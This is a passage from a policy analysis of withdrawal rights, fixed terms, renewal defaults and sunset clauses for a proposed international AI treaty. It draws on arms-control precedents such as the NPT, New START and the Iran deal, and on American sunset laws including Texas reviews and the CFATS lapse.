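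None of these proposals became a general obligation. The 2005 conference ended without agreed conclusions, and many non-aligned countries resisted what they saw as new conditions on an existing right to leave. In Resolution 1887 (2009), the Security Council urged, but did not require, exporters to insist that inspections continue on the material and equipment they supplied. The Council never adopted Goldschmidt's rule, and the parties have not amended the treaty.

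Supply agreements have gone further. Since 1978, American law has required most countries that buy US nuclear technology to accept inspections of it for as long as they hold it, even if the supply agreement ends. The United States can also demand the technology back if the buyer abandons its inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such conditions would not have stopped North Korea, which built its main plutonium reactor itself. They might work better for AI chips, because a handful of companies make nearly all the advanced ones, though China is trying to build its own industry.

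The failure in 2005 also suggests that founders should settle the duties of former members before the treaty enters into force. After that, any member that thinks it might leave has a reason to block such duties.

### Disarming the departing state

Article XV, paragraph 3 of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI requires a departing state to use the 12-month notice period to prove that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. In particular, the state must give up its advanced chip-making equipment and all its "covered chip clusters", meaning groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. It can either move the chips and equipment to a place outside the country that the treaty's Executive Council approves, or make them permanently unusable.

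A state would lose far more under this rule than it had gained from membership. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the duty would apply to many ordinary businesses and universities, and most of their chips would have been in the country before the treaty existed. Finke has in mind a state that leaves to keep up with an outsider about to overtake the members, but the rule would defeat that purpose because the state would have to give up its own chips first.

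Paragraph 4 keeps a former member subject to Article XII, on "Protective Actions". If there is credible evidence that any state, inside or outside the treaty, is trying to build superintelligence, a member may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips, or destroy AI hardware by military action. The action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, the member must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its aims and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not annex territory. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. Since the United States and China would be the Council's first members, each would help judge its own conduct.

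The legal basis for using force against a former member is weak. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. A training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The Charter also prevails over other treaties. Members can promise not to retaliate against one another, but a state that has left could argue that the promise no longer binds it.

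Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the surrender rules "go beyond what we readily find in the historical record of withdrawal provisions". They justify the continued threat of Protective Actions by citing the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea in 2006, after it had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This precedent is weaker than they need, because the Council acted under its own powers over all UN members and authorised sanctions, not force. It also could not impose sanctions on the United States or China, which can veto its decisions.

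### Building the barrier into the hardware

A government that decides to leave may refuse to hand over its chips. Scher and colleagues list three ways to make refusing less useful, though their draft includes none of them. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either permanently shut off the other's chips. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Or members could place their most important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner left.

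Chips with a shut-off switch keep running until somebody uses it, whereas licensed chips stop unless every required country renews the licence. A departing member's licensed chips would therefore stop even if the other members were too slow or divided to respond. But any one of the required countries could also disable a loyal member's data centres by not renewing. Hosting chips abroad avoids complicated locks, but it gives the host country leverage over the other members and doesn't stop a departing member from making new chips at home.

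All of this depends on locks that can withstand a government that physically holds the chips. Scher and colleagues say that firmware updates could allow tracking of today's chips, but that determined states could defeat it. Stronger mechanisms still need development.

Forethought's proposal uses similar barriers mainly to guard against the United States, which might otherwise seize the project's data centres once they had produced AGI. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Besides sharing the shut-off switches, the founders would each hold part of the model's encrypted weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. Nobody could decrypt the weights unless two thirds of the founders (six of the nine that Forethought suggests) agreed.

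If the United States left, it would need five other founders to help it unlock the stored model. The same rule could hurt the founders who remained. They could lose three members and still have the six they needed, but after a fourth departure they could not unlock the model unless they had already divided it again among themselves. Encryption also protects a model less well while it is running, because the chips normally have to work with decrypted weights. The shut-off switches matter because a state that seized a working data centre might get the decrypted weights.

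### Is an exit right on these terms worth having?

The MIRI draft arguably offers a right to leave in name only. A departing state would escape its dues and the Executive Council's future decisions, but it would lose most of its AI industry and could still face military action if it tried to rebuild it. Some governments would refuse to sign. Those that signed could be treated badly, as the bargaining model of Daßler and colleagues shows. In the earlier example, the majority could take up to 7 from a bloc that would lose 4 by leaving, and up to 23 if the bloc would lose 20.

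Scher and colleagues reply that the surrender of chips is meant to make force less necessary. If a country left and kept its data centres without inspectors, its rivals would have to guess what it was doing, and they might attack on weak evidence if they thought a few months' lead could be decisive. They would not have to guess if the country had verifiably given up its chips. Stating the consequences in the treaty also makes a government less likely to leave in the belief that nobody will respond.

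The reply is convincing for a state that wants to leave but not to race. Such a state can prove its intentions, and its rivals have good reason to leave it alone. The reply is much less convincing for a state that leaves to build superintelligence, because that state will not hand over its chips. Its refusal would warn the others up to a year before the exit took effect, but it would also bring the confrontation forward. If the state were the United States or China, the others might reasonably decide not to carry out their threat against a nuclear power. The terms would then bind weaker countries much more tightly than the two whose departure would matter most.

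Softer terms could keep part of the benefit. A treaty could require a departing state to return only the chips it obtained through membership, and let it keep the rest under continued inspection for running existing models. That would leave more risk than the MIRI draft accepts, since the state could expel the inspectors and start training. If a treaty does require a state to surrender its chips, storing them abroad is better than destroying them, because the state could recover them if the remaining members later lifted the limits or if its claim that the body had been captured proved correct.

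## Fixed terms and renewal votes in international agreements

A government that wants to leave a treaty has to act alone and take the blame, but when a fixed term runs out, the governments that want to keep the treaty have to act. Drafters who choose a fixed term must decide how long it lasts, what happens if nobody acts before it ends, and whose votes can renew it.

Helfer cites the legal scholar Richard Bilder, who argued that an agreement of limited duration has less need for more specific safeguards. A government that would never sign a permanent AI treaty without an exit clause might sign a three-year treaty without one.

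### How long the term runs

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a fixed term and became permanent. The American draft of 1965 and the Soviet draft of 1967 both had unlimited duration. According to *Networked Nonproliferation*, a book on the treaty's extension, the United States' European allies demanded the 25-year term because they worried about the treaty's effect on their security and economies. They could not tell how nuclear technology would develop or whether they would lose out on it. Countries without a leading AI industry would have much the same worry about a permanent limit on AI.

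The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970 and required a conference 25 years later to decide, by a majority of the parties, how long to extend it. Many countries without nuclear weapons disliked the idea of a permanent extension. The Acronym Institute (1995), a British disarmament research group, recorded that 175 of the 178 parties attended the conference and that many non-nuclear countries saw periodic extension votes and five-yearly reviews as their only leverage over the nuclear powers.

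When the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty met in 1995 to decide how long to extend it, the states that wanted fixed terms did not have enough votes to insist on them. The conference record lists three rival proposals (United Nations, 1995). Canada's proposal for indefinite extension had the support of 103 states at first and 111 later, with 90 needed for a majority. Indonesia and 13 other states proposed repeated 25-year terms, and Mexico submitted its own proposal.

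Supporters of extending the treaty permanently could have won a vote, but they wanted consensus, which gave other states bargaining power. According to *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020), Indonesia and South Africa tied the extension to stronger reviews and a set of disarmament principles. The principles called for a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996, negotiations on a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to cut arsenals. According to the Acronym Institute, the Arab states made their agreement depend on progress over Israel's nuclear weapons. They got a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The NPT Review and Extension Conference (1995) then declared, without a vote, that "as a majority exists" for indefinite extension, the treaty would continue indefinitely.

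The extension in this bargain was legally binding at once, while the disarmament promises were political and depended on governments choosing to keep them. Governments finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force. They have not concluded a ban on producing material for weapons or established the Middle East zone. Kimball (2026) reports in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that the 2026 review conference could not even agree to reaffirm the decisions of 1995. It was the third review conference in a row to end without consensus. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) mainly blames a dispute over Iran for the failure, but adds that Russia, China and Iran also blocked a purely procedural agreement on improving the reviews.

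The renewal vote gave the non-nuclear states limited leverage, because letting the treaty expire would have freed their own neighbours to build nuclear weapons. If they had kept that vote and renewal had required unanimity, the quarrel over Iran could have ended the treaty in May 2026. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* records that the conference's president called its failure "disastrous for this regime". The treaty's limits still stayed in force the next day. The non-nuclear states would have done better to accept another fixed term that became permanent only when the test-ban treaty entered into force. Countries that accept a limit on AI in return for promised access to its benefits could ask for something similar.

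The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 combined a fixed term with automatic continuation. It was to stay in force until 31 December 1936. If no party gave notice by the end of 1934, it would continue indefinitely, and any party could then end it for everyone on two years' notice. The treaty allowed Japan only three tons of battleships for every five it allowed Britain or the United States. Japan gave notice in the last days of December 1934, a move that Time wrote that week "all the world had long expected".

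The notice period in the Washington Naval Treaty worked as the drafters had planned. The treaty required the parties to meet within a year of a notice of termination, and they met in London in December 1935. Japan demanded naval equality, the others refused, and Japan walked out the following month. Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty in March 1936 that limited the size of warships but not their number. The outbreak of war made it moot three years later.

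The parties' actions around the expiry date are more instructive for AI. A second naval treaty, signed in London in 1930, had barred Britain, the United States and Japan from starting new battleships until the end of 1936. Britain laid down two on 1 January 1937. Japan started the Yamato that November, at almost double the size the Washington treaty had allowed. Battleships take a long time to design, so both navies had done much of the work while the limits were still in force.

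The 1930 treaty also set different durations for its parts. Its limits on warships ended in 1936, but its rules on how submarines must treat merchant ships had no time limit. Submarine crews widely ignored those rules in the Second World War, but giving provisions different durations is still a useful approach. An AI treaty could set a short term for a limit on training and make the duty to report serious accidents permanent.

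New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired automatically. It entered into force on 5 February 2011 for ten years, and the parties could extend it by no more than five. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, President Trump offered a short extension in late 2020 on conditions that Russia rejected. President Biden agreed to the full five years two weeks after taking office, days before the treaty was due to expire. If the treaty had entered into force a month earlier, it would have expired before Biden's inauguration.

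New START allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia had already used by 2026. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine, and both sides had stopped exchanging data, though American officials found no large-scale Russian breach of the limits. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the main limits for another year without inspections. Trump said this sounded like a good idea but did not take it up, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that the American government wanted new talks that included China.

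The expiry did not lead to an immediate build-up. PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits* reports that Russia promised later that month to observe the limits as long as the United States did. But the expiry has left the two largest nuclear arsenals without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972. On 19 November 2026, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement included no steps towards limits, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that they set no timetable.

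The United States and Russia had an earlier lapse between treaties. START I, New START's predecessor, expired in December 2009, 14 months before New START took effect, and inspections stopped during the gap. This did little harm because the two governments were already negotiating a replacement and promised to act in the old treaty's spirit. Goodwill between governments would not stop a company from taking advantage of a similar gap between AI treaties.

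### How parties prepare for the expiry date

The economist Bård Harstad has shown how a treaty's expiry date distorts behaviour long before it arrives. His 2012 paper *Climate Contracts* models countries that can write their emissions limits into a treaty but not their investments in clean technology. A country that invests heavily will be able to cut emissions cheaply, so at the next negotiation its partners will expect it to cut more. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which one party pays for an investment and the others capture part of the return through bargaining.

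Invented numbers make the effect easier to see. Suppose a country can spend 6 on technology that will save it 1 a year for ten years. The treaty has t years left, and in the next negotiation the country's partners will capture half of whatever savings remain. The country keeps:

t + (10 − t) ÷ 2 = 5 + t ÷ 2

The technology costs the country 6 and produces savings of 10, however long the treaty has left to run. With all ten years left, the country keeps the full 10 and investing is clearly worthwhile. With two years left, it keeps 6 and only breaks even. With one year left, it keeps 5.5 and does not invest. Under a two-year treaty, the country would therefore never have a good reason to invest.

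Harstad finds that investment is too low when a treaty is short-term or close to expiring. He proposes making short-term treaties more demanding, tightening limits as the end approaches, and renegotiating before the old treaty expires.

In an AI treaty, the equivalent of clean technology would be anything that made a limit easier to live with, such as better uses for existing models or cheaper inspections. A country that had learned to prosper under a training cap could expect the others to ask it to accept a lower one, which would discourage it from investing in these improvements. Chips resemble a new coal plant, and countries would have an incentive to stockpile them. A country with a large idle stock loses more from renewal, so it can demand a higher allowance in return for its vote. If the treaty lapses, it can start training at once.

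Suppose a stockpile costs 10. It is worth 40 to its owner if the treaty lapses, and 4 in concessions if the members renew it. With p as the chance of a lapse, buying the chips pays when:

40p + 4(1 − p) > 10

This is true when p is above one sixth, or about 17 per cent. If the stockpile won no concessions, p would have to be above 25 per cent, so the chance to win concessions in the renewal negotiation makes hoarding attractive at a lower risk of lapse. When one country buys chips, the others raise their estimate of p and buy their own, which may make the treaty very difficult to renew even if everyone meant to renew it. Chips become outdated within a few years, so most of the buying would probably come near the end of the term.

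Besides buying, developers would lobby over renewal. Finke points out that an expiry date gives everyone who wants to influence that decision a common moment to organise around. He also expects that members might have to extend the limits to cover preparations for the period after expiry, which would make the agreement harder to enforce.

New START offers a precedent for limiting preparations. Each side could deploy up to 700 missile launchers and bombers and own up to 800 in total, which kept the reserve small. The treaty did much less to limit spare warheads. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that both arsenals could nearly double if the two countries fully loaded their existing missiles and bombers. Some of this loading would take years, but crews could load the bombers within days or weeks. An AI treaty that capped training but not chips would leave a similar gap. The chip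 controls in the draft by Scher and colleagues would largely close it.

### The cost of renewing often

A short term lets members correct mistakes sooner, but it gives them more chances to let the treaty lapse by accident. Suppose each renewal has a 10 per cent chance of accidental failure, perhaps because of an election or a dispute about something else. Over ten years, a treaty with a two-year term needs five renewals and one with a five-year term needs two. The chance of at least one lapse is:

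Two-year term: 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 per cent

Five-year term: 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent

If members can correct a mistake only at renewal, and a mistake is equally likely to appear at any point in the term, they will wait half a term on average to correct it. That is one year with the two-year term and two and a half years with the five-year term. The shorter term therefore cuts the average wait by a year and a half but more than doubles the risk of a lapse.

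Drafters can improve on both figures. Members have less need for a short term if they can adjust technical limits between renewals. Voting a year before expiry also gives them time to try again if the first vote fails. If half of the failed votes succeed at the second attempt, the chance of failure at each renewal drops to 5 per cent, and the risk of a lapse within ten years falls to about 23 per cent for the two-year term and 10 per cent for the five-year term. The drawback is that a failed early vote gives developers a year's notice that the agreement may lapse, so they can start buying chips.

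The 10 per cent figure is based on the assumption that renewals fail by chance. Many fail because a government wants them to, and in those cases the treaty's default matters more than the number of votes.

### What happens if nobody acts

The Non-Proliferation Treaty had no provision for what would happen if the 1995 conference failed to decide on an extension. Some developing countries asserted that the treaty would then expire. Graham, in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty*, rejected this, citing the text and the negotiating history. The wording supports Graham's view, since it offered the conference only a choice between kinds of extension, with no option to terminate. But nobody wanted to test the point, and the doubt gave opponents of permanent extension a threat they might not have had under a clearer text.

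Two investigations ordered by the UN Security Council ended because of a clear default: they would expire unless the Council voted to renew them. Renewal required votes in favour from at least nine of the Council's 15 members and no vote against from any of the five permanent members.

In August 2015 the Council created a joint team with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. The team had a one-year mandate, which the Council renewed in 2016. Russia vetoed a second renewal in October 2017, two days before the team reported that the Syrian government, Russia's ally, was responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. In November Russia vetoed another renewal and then a 30-day extension that 12 of the 15 members supported, and the mandate ended that night.

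The UN Security Council set up a panel of experts in 2009 to monitor sanctions on North Korea and renewed its mandate every year until March 2024, when Russia vetoed the renewal. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. The panel had been investigating reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons in breach of the sanctions. It closed at the end of April.

The UN sanctions on North Korea had no expiry date, so they survived the Russian veto that closed the panel of experts monitoring them. Russia could not have lifted the sanctions without nine Security Council votes and the consent of the United States, Britain and France. Before the vote, it had asked for an expiry date on the sanctions too, which would have let it end them by vetoing their renewal. An AI treaty with permanent limits and a temporary inspectorate would have the same weakness, because a member that could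 block the inspectorate's renewal could then cheat without having to change the limits.

Governments later restored some of the investigation and monitoring they had lost. In June 2018 the members of the OPCW, where no country has a veto, voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. However, the vote came seven months after the Syrian mandate had ended. In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, formed their own team to monitor the North Korean sanctions, but it does not act on behalf of the UN.

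Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a single veto in the Security Council could restore sanctions. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Council lifted its sanctions. Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the United States had negotiated the deal, and any of them that remained in it could complain to the Council of serious non-performance by Iran. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Russia could veto a resolution that punished Iran, but it could not use its veto to stop the old sanctions from returning, because the United States, Britain or France could veto the resolution needed to keep them lifted.

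The provisions of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal were set to expire in stages. The UN arms embargo ended after five years and restrictions on missiles after eight. The caps on how far Iran could enrich uranium and how much enriched uranium it could keep were to last 15 years. Inspectors were to monitor the production of centrifuge parts for 20 years and the supply of uranium ore concentrate for 25. Critics objected that Iran could wait for the main limits to end. Supporters could answer that inspectors would still be monitoring Iran after those limits ended. The same order would be sensible for an AI treaty, where the duty to account for chips should outlast the limit on using them.

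The snapback was timed worse, because it expired after ten years, on 18 October 2025, several years before the uranium caps it was meant to enforce. Britain, France and Germany therefore had to trigger it by that date or lose the option. By 2025 the United States had left the deal and Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, against a limit of 3.67 per cent. The three governments offered to postpone the deadline if Iran restored access for inspectors and returned to talks. Iran did not meet their conditions, and they triggered the snapback on 28 August, 51 days before it was due to expire.

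On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members supported continued relief, so no veto was needed to block it. A week later the same four supported a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the decision by six months. The UN sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

Iran, Russia and China said that the snapback of UN sanctions was invalid because the three European governments had not kept their side of the nuclear deal and had skipped its dispute procedure. On 18 October they declared that the Security Council's resolution on the deal and all its provisions had expired. The European governments and the United States replied that the older sanctions were back in force and had no end date. Two permanent members of the Council thus refused to recognise sanctions that the other three considered binding, and no court had the authority to settle the question.

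In 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal, the United States tried to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions. It argued that the Security Council's resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's other 14 members rejected this argument or did not support it, and the sanctions stayed off. An AI treaty with a snapback should specify whether a former member can use it and who decides if members disagree. It should also keep the snapback in force for at least as long as the limits it is meant to enforce. A snapback changes only what the law requires, so it would be more effective if the restored limit took effect through something the members controlled, such as the supply of chips.

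### Whose vote decides

The same vote can protect a regime or end it, depending on the default.

| Arrangement | Length | If nobody acts | Who can change that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years, then permanent | Disputed before 1995 | A majority of the parties |
| Washington Naval Treaty | To the end of 1936 | Continues | Any one party, with two years' notice |
| New START | 10 years, plus up to 5 | Ends | Both parties together |
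| Syria investigation and North Korea panel | About a year at a time | Ends | Nine Council members, with no veto |
| Iran's sanctions relief after a complaint | 30 days | Ends, and sanctions return | Nine Council members, with no veto |

Majority renewal worked for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 partly because the minority could see that it would lose. The extension also bound states that would have preferred a shorter one. The danger for an AI body is that a majority that benefits from the regime could renew it forever.

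Renewal could require a double majority, meaning most members overall and most of the members without advanced AI projects, so that neither group could keep the body going alone. This would increase the risk of a lapse, because either group could refuse. The rule would make sense for the body's intrusive powers, while a simple majority could renew the inspectors' basic access to data centres, which other members would miss most during a lapse.

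No voting rule can keep the United States or China in a regime it has decided to abandon, but the rule can change what the country has to do to leave. If the agreement expires unless renewed, the country can let it lapse without saying anything, whereas if the agreement continues by default, the country has to announce its withdrawal and serve a notice period with inspectors still present.

### Five years, then two

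Finke proposes a five-year agreement to cap the computation used in training. During that time a new organisation would draw up the conditions for relaxing the cap. If the members had not agreed on those conditions by the end of the fifth year, they could agree to extend the agreement for another two years or let it end.

Finke's model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members were not yet sure what measures they needed and promised mainly to do research. Finke reverses the order because AI moves too fast for research to come first. The restrictions would start immediately, and members would decide later how to lift them. They might also set better conditions for lifting them after seeing how safety research fared under the cap. This is a good reason for a fixed first term. A government that doubts the danger is also more likely to accept a five-year commitment than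 an open-ended one.

The default is the weak part. Finke assumes that the signatories are China and the members of NATO, which has 32. If all 33 had to agree to an extension, and each had an independent 2 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refused would be:

1 − 0.98³³ = 49 per cent

Real governments would pressure a lone holdout, so the true risk might be much lower. Finke also suggests that agreement from a chosen group of signatories could be enough. For a group of five, the same calculation gives a risk of about 10 per cent. But the group would have to include the United States and China, and either could refuse.

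Deliberate refusal is a bigger problem than bad luck. A member that wanted the cap to end could reject every proposed condition for five years and then refuse the extension. The other members would know this and might accept weak conditions because the alternative was no cap. If the negotiations fail, only a plain time limit remains of the proposal. Finke ranks accuracy as the most important quality in a test for loosening limits and gives a plain time limit a low score for it.

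A default of continuation would have the opposite bias, since the most cautious member could block every condition and keep the cap forever. But Finke's agreement already lets any member withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, so governments do not need automatic termination to protect them from a permanent cap.

The length of the term raises a separate difficulty. If algorithms keep improving at the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, five years under a fixed cap would have the same effect as multiplying the cap by:

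3⁵ = 243

The cap might still be in force in the fifth year but no longer prevent much. Five years is a reasonable time to build an organisation and negotiate, but members would need to be able to tighten the cap well before then.

A gradual ending would suit this proposal better than either default. The members could vote on the conditions at the end of the fourth year. If they failed to agree, the cap would continue to the end of the seventh year and then triple each year, reaching 27 times its original level after three years, while inspections continued. No developer would gain much by stockpiling chips for a single date, and a member that blocked agreement would get a gradual loosening of the cap rather than its sudden removal. Cautious governments would reasonably object that the cap should never rise without evidence that this is safe, but they would have more time to find that evidence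 than if the whole agreement ended on one day.

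## Sunset clauses in national law

A national legislature can put an expiry date on a single law or power. It can also pass a general sunset statute, which closes each of many agencies on a set date unless legislators vote to keep it. The US Congress has mostly set expiry dates one at a time, for surveillance powers, tax breaks and security programmes. American states have used general statutes more, beginning with Colorado in 1976.

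An accidental lapse does less damage when the sunset clause applies to one of a regulator's powers rather than to the regulator itself. Suppose Congress created a permanent AI regulator whose power to block models expired after five years. If legislators failed to renew the power, the regulator would still have its staff, test results and contacts inside the companies, and Congress could restore the power later without having to rebuild the regulator.

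### Why legislators set expiry dates

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argues in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that expiry dates suit newly recognised risks. Legislators know little about a new danger, and they may overreact if a shocking event has just drawn their attention to it. A temporary law makes them decide again once they have seen how it works, instead of committing them to their first estimate. For example, an AI law passed in 2027 might require tests that turn out to be poor at identifying dangerous models, and an expiry date would give Congress a reason to reconsider them.

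Legislators learn from a temporary law only if somebody gathers the evidence. Sofia Ranchordás's *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014) compares sunset clauses with experimental laws, which try out a rule for a limited time on a limited group. She wants lawmakers to fix the length of the trial and the method of evaluation at the start. She also disputes the common complaint that temporary laws prevent people from planning. A company can prepare for a rule to end in 2031 if it knows that date in advance, whereas a legislature can repeal a permanent law at any time.

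Expiry dates also make bargaining easier. Opponents of a bill lose less if it will end in five years, so some of them may let it pass. But Gersen points out that supporters must later assemble a majority again to keep the law.

A law that must be renewed gives legislators more control over the agency that applies it. The agency usually knows more than they do, and under a permanent statute it can be slow to share that knowledge. If an AI regulator stretched its definition of a dangerous model to cover hospital software, Congress could refuse to renew its powers until the regulator accepted a narrower definition.

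### What critics expect at renewal

Rebecca Kysar, a tax scholar, argues in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) that temporary tax breaks encourage lobbying. Each time a tax break nears expiry, its beneficiaries lobby Congress to renew it, and legislators can collect campaign contributions from them again. Total contributions need not rise, since a company should pay less for a five-year exemption than for a permanent one. But repeated renewals favour groups that can afford to lobby every time. AI companies employ permanent lobbyists, while members of the public who supported a safety law after an accident may have lost interest by the time it comes up for renewal.

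Renewal can also become routine. Congress created a temporary tax credit for research spending in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. For most of that period few people doubted the credit would continue, so the expiry dates created work for lobbyists and accountants but led to little rethinking of the policy.

Lack of time can lead legislators both to renew laws routinely and to let them lapse by accident. They may have time to vote for an extension but not to study the law, or they may not have time to vote before it expires.

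### Agency sunset review in the American states

General sunset statutes began as a remedy for regulatory capture. The political scientist Theodore Lowi proposed in *The End of Liberalism* (1969) that agencies should expire after a fixed number of years, because he thought they came to serve the interests they regulated. Common Cause, a citizens' lobbying group, took up the idea in Colorado, whose 1976 law applied to regulatory bodies such as occupational licensing boards. By 1981, thirty-five other states had adopted sunset laws.

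Enthusiasm for sunset laws faded quickly. North Carolina repealed its law in 1981, four years after passing it. In *Sunset: A Survey and Analysis of the State Experience* (1990), the political scientist Richard Kearney found that twelve states had repealed or suspended theirs. Reviews took a lot of staff time, lobbyists for the threatened agencies crowded the hearings, and legislators closed few sizeable agencies. Colorado's first round of reviews abolished a few very small boards and cost far more than the closures saved. Kearney found better evidence that reviews improved the surviving agencies, though it is harder to put a dollar value on that benefit.

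A threat to close an agency works only if somebody might carry it out. Legislators could plausibly abolish a board that licensed barbers, but nobody expected them to close the highway department. An AI regulator might be easy to abolish at first, then become much harder to close once companies, courts and other governments had come to rely on its approvals. Its expiry date could still force a review, but it would put much less pressure on the regulator to behave well.

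### The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission

Texas has kept its sunset system since 1977. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) lists 134 agencies and other bodies due for review over the next twelve years, an average of 22 every two years. The presiding officers of the legislature's two chambers choose the commission's twelve members, five legislators from each chamber and two members of the public.

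The current round takes nearly two years. Each agency under review published a self-evaluation in September 2025. The commission's staff then have until January 2027 to question the agency, take confidential comments from the public and publish a report. The commission holds a public hearing on each agency and later votes on what to recommend. The legislature considers a bill on each agency between January and June 2027. If the bill passes, the agency usually continues for another twelve years, and if it fails, the agency may take up to a year to wind down.

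The staff work through a statutory list of questions, which ask whether the agency has achieved its mission, whether it does things the law never authorised, whether it enforces its conflict-of-interest rules, and whether a less burdensome approach would still protect the public. Reviewers asking these questions would catch several of the mistakes an AI regulator might make, including overreach and some forms of capture. The review would also need people who understand AI, and a legislature's staff might include few of them.

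The commission has carried out 603 reviews since 1977, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*. Texas has abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright and abolished another 54 while moving their work to other agencies or merging them. The shares are roughly:

Abolished outright: 42 ÷ 603 = 7 per cent

Merged or transferred: 54 ÷ 603 = 9 per cent

That leaves about 507 reviews, most of which must have ended with the agency still in place. The number of surviving agencies is different, because the commission has reviewed many agencies more than once and some bodies under review cannot be abolished. Outright closures have also become rare. Texas had made 37 by about 2013 and has made only about five since.

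The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission credits its reviews with $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue, or $17 for every dollar the state has spent on it since 1985, though it has an obvious interest in a high figure. The state pays for one permanent staff that learns how to review agencies, which may explain why the system lasted in Texas after other states abandoned theirs.

The main weakness is that every sunset bill has to pass, so legislators who want something else can attach it to the bill or hold the bill back. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative research group, complains that special interests have used the process to make government bigger, and proposes removing the provisions that force the legislature to act. According to the Texas Comptroller, the transport department's sunset bill failed in 2009, and legislators needed a short special session to keep the department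 going.

In a worse case in 2017, the lieutenant governor of Texas, who presides over the state Senate, held back a bill that would have extended the state's medical licensing board and four smaller boards. He wanted a special session on other subjects, including which public toilets transgender people could use. He got the session, and legislators extended the boards but did not pass the toilet bill. The threat worked because nobody involved wanted Texas to stop licensing doctors. A politician with no interest in AI could hold up an AI regulator's renewal in the same way to gain something unrelated.

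Texas's twelve-year review cycle would not suit AI either, because it is far too long. A two-year cycle would leave the regulator almost permanently under review, since the process takes 21 months from the self-evaluation to the end of the legislative session. Reviews every four or five years would be more practical, with quicker technical changes in between.

### Chemical plants after July 2023

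The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards expired without Congress ever deciding to end them. The programme required companies that held large amounts of dangerous chemicals to report them to the federal government, and the plants at highest risk had to write security plans and admit inspectors. Congress had extended it four times with support from both parties, according to HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*.

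In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) programme for two more years. A motion to take up the bill in the Senate failed on 26 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). The programme expired on 28 July, with senators away for the summer. One senator, Rand Paul of Kentucky, had objected to the motion. The Senate often passes uncontroversial bills by unanimous consent, which any member can refuse. The majority can override a refusal, but this can take days of debate, and there was no time for that before the summer recess.

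When the programme lapsed, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) immediately lost its power to inspect plants, require companies to report their chemicals or make them follow their own security plans. It could only encourage companies to keep their protections, according to CISA's *Unofficial Redline of the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Technical Amendments*. The government also stopped checking people with access to the plants against its list of suspected terrorists (Bloomberg Law, *Terrorist Vetting, Chemical Oversight Skipped Under Rule Gap*, 2023). Four months after the lapse, Murray, the agency's head of chemical security, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that the country had no regulatory programme of this kind for the first time in 15 years. Congress had not restored it more than two years after it expired.

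The harm from the lapse is hard to measure, because fences stay up after the law requiring them expires and most companies have their own reasons to prevent theft. But the government gradually loses track of which plants hold which chemicals. An AI regulator would lose track much faster, because a list of the most capable models is out of date within months.

A different default would have prevented this accident. If a vote by either chamber had been enough to extend the programme for a year, the House vote would have kept it running. Such a rule might face a constitutional challenge, because a US law normally needs the approval of both chambers and the president. Congress could avoid the problem by writing an automatic one-year extension into the original law.

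### The cyber law that keeps expiring

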